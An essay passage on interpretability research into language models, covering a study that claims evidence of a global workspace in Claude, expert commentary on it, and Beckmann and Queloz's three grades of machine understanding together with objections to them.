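According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work separately, and we become aware of something when it enters a shared workspace where many of them can use it. The researchers looked for five properties that psychologists associate with this kind of awareness. A person can

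- report what is in the workspace
- deliberately bring something into it or dismiss it
- reason with it step by step
- put the same content to many different uses
- hold only a small part of the brain's activity in it at once.

They found evidence of all five in the contents that the lens picks out. When they suppressed these contents, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning.

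This is much like Morgan's contrast between the focal and the marginal. In both, a few things can be described and reasoned about, while many others affect behavior but can't be reported. The lens even shows "halfway", a relation between the numbers counted so far and the number requested, as a separate item. But Morgan's marginal transitions were experiences that a child dimly felt, and we cannot learn from the lens whether Claude feels anything. He also thought that a relation becomes focal when somebody looks back and notices it, whereas the lens shows only that a word is available. The lens mostly detects single words, so it may miss a relation that takes a phrase to describe.

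In one experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement vanished when the researchers suppressed the words that the training had made available. In this case, what the model was ready to say about its conduct affected its conduct. We don't know whether Claude was unable to report how it added 36 and 59 because its estimates never entered the workspace, since the addition experiment used an older model and a different method.

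*Verbalizable Representations* takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. It also notes that signals in the brain's workspace travel in loops, while the sharing it found in the model happens in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Anthropic invited several experts to respond and introduces them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, had developed and tested the brain theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that Anthropic's report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the study, but it does not replace an independent replication.

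Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download, so outsiders can at least try the tool. It also says that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models understand some things. They assume that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three grades of understanding by what a network connects.

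| Grade | What the network has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal state for the many forms in which a thing appears | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to pictures and to descriptions in many languages |
| State of the world | Links between such states that match the facts | The board inside the Othello network |
| Principled | A compact procedure that covers many facts | The circuit for adding on a 113-hour clock |

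They also require that the internal state affect what the model does. Anthropic's researchers showed this for the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

These grades, like Hobhouse's, form a series, but only the highest comes close to what Morgan called reason. Even at the highest grade, the network learned its procedure during training and can only apply it. Beckmann and Queloz thought language models were worse at discovering a new principle during a task, but they wrote this before GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games.

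One objection to Beckmann and Queloz is that their highest grade of understanding is too easy to meet. A pocket calculator has a compact circuit that gives the right answer to every sum, but hardly anyone would say that it understands addition. They could reply that the network learned its circuit from examples, while a calculator's circuit is designed. But then understanding depends partly on how a mechanism arose, which we cannot tell by examining the mechanism. A person who understands the 113-hour clock could also work out how many hours to go back from 13 to reach 55, whereas the network was trained only to add.

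Another objection is that researchers may see more order in a network than there is. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the usual methods for finding features can pick up statistical accidents. Thomas Heap and his colleagues found apparently meaningful features in networks that had random connections and had learned nothing. Interventions are a good safeguard, because changing an accidental pattern is unlikely to change the network's answer in the way the pattern's label predicts.

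But a mechanism can pass that test and still contribute little to most of the model's answers. Language models can contain many mechanisms and tend to use several at once, some sophisticated and some crude. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to the verdict of an enormous committee whose members vary greatly in expertise. Jack Merullo and his colleagues separated some of these mechanisms. When they removed the parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs, it lost much of its ability to recite memorised text, while its logical reasoning largely survived.

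In other experiments, researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to its subject matter often outweigh it. Models readily accept that if all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, then all apples are fruits. They are less likely to accept that if all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions, though Beckmann and Queloz count this as equally valid. People are also swayed by how plausible an argument sounds. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models because they can notice a shortcut and override it, but the four-card puzzle suggests that people often don't.

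Knowing that a model has a logical circuit does not prove that the circuit was responsible when the model correctly accepts the argument about fruit. Researchers could test this by disabling the mechanisms that respond to the subject matter. If the model then accepted both valid arguments and rejected an invalid one about fruit that sounded just as sensible, they could conclude that the logical circuit was responsible.
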